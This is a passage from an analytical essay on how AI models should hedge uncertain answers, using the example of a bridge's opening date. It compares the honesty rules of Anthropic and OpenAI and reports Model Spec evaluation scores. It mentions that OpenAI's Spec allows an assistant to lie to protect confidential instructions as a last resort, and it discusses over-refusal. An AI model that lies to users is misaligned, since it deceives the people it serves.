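One objection is that hedges lose their meaning when they appear everywhere. In the earlier example, an assistant hedged 100 of its 1,000 answers, and 30 of those were wrong. Suppose another assistant hedges 900 answers, including 49 of the 50 that are wrong. Only 5.4 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong, hardly more than the overall 5 per cent. A user with $5 at stake would be right to ignore these hedges, because searching after one saves an expected 22 cents and takes a dollar's worth of time.

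Evans and colleagues consider the same risk and compare such caveats to terms of service, which almost nobody reads. They expect irritated users to push developers towards fewer caveats. That pressure could also remove useful ones, since people may prefer a confident answer to an accurate one. But a uniform minimum doesn't require constant hedging. An assistant that is 98 per cent sure of a famous bridge's date can give it without a hedge, and the user can then infer that the assistant is confident.

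Caution also makes assistants less useful. If an assistant declines 100 questions on which it is 60 per cent confident, it prevents 40 wrong answers but withholds 60 right ones. This leaves people like the walker worse off, because a right date helps them more than a wrong one harms them. The scoring rule also treats 1932 as no better than 1732, though an error of two years would hardly matter to the walker, who only wanted a rough idea of the bridge's age. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores the size of errors. Both points are reasons to prefer a hedged answer or a range to no answer.

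The objection that readers may ignore hedges is harder to answer, because the uniform minimum depends on the walker noticing "probably". A range may work better. A walker who forgets the hedge in "probably 1932" is left with a false belief, while one who hears "I'm not sure of the year" and "between 1930 and 1935" can forget the first part and still believe something true. The same applies when a reporter drops the hedge before publishing. An experiment could test this by asking people a day later what the assistant had told them.

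Many questions can't be answered with a range. If someone asks whether a bridge can take a ten-tonne lorry and the assistant is 60 per cent confident that it can, the assistant can only state its doubt prominently or decline to answer. With a lorry at stake, it should do one of these and also refer the driver to the posted weight limit.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

In Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying you love a gift you dislike. They want honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, though the document doesn't list it as one. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

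Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be calibrated and to admit doubt or ignorance "when relevant". Answering with a flat "1932" would break this rule, because it conveys more confidence than the assistant has. But a model could interpret "when relevant" to exclude its doubt about a bridge when the user is only curious. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against hedging everything, and say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

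The constitution's honesty standard is largely independent of stakes. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it isn't endorsing tarot. Askell and Carlsmith want more care on subjects such as alternative medicine, where a user could come to harm, but they attribute this more to Claude's duty to avoid harm than to its duty to be honest. This is close to a uniform minimum standard of honesty, with additional care where users could be harmed.

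The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also bans white lies (OpenAI, 2025). If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the assistant shouldn't say it is sure she will. By default, it also shouldn't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A 40 per cent chance that the date is wrong seems to count as such information.

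Unlike Anthropic's near-absolute rule, OpenAI's is a default that explicit instructions can override. For example, OpenAI considers it correct for a chatbot to say it doesn't know which model it runs on if the company deploying it has told it to. Under the Spec, lying is also preferable to revealing information that a higher-level instruction has marked as confidential, though only as a last resort. These exceptions wouldn't affect the bridge question unless someone had told the assistant to sound certain. The rule about expressing uncertainty matters more for the walker than the rule against lying, but it was only a guideline, and therefore weaker, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog review of the February 2025 version.

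OpenAI's guidance is more explicit about stakes in places. The assistant should be especially open about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. When a request is unclear, it should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. If asked about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should assume the user means the city in New York and mention the assumption. This guidance is about working out what the user means, but the same reasoning would support a quick, hedged answer about the bridge.

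According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document on 18 August 2026 to add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and to clarify how assistants should handle questions based on false or unsupported assumptions.

OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target, and its models don't always meet it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested several of them on 596 short prompts covering every part of the Spec that applies to text conversations. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. These percentages cover more than honesty, including matters such as whether a chatbot sticks to writing a single haiku, but Guo and Wolfe report that honesty and transparency also improved across these generations. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously,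 because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests come up.

GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also received the highest score. Researchers had checked the grading instructions against human judgments, but a model may still overrate answers that resemble its own. Anthropic has its own evaluation, Constitutional Adherence, which also covers honesty, according to a web summary of *Claude's Constitution*.

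Grading answers one at a time can't show whether a model is calibrated. A grader that knows how unsure the model was can notice that "The bridge opened in 1932" needed a hedge. But "probably 1932" can be well calibrated even though the bridge opened in 1934. Measuring calibration requires the kind of test proposed earlier, which compares error rates across many answers.
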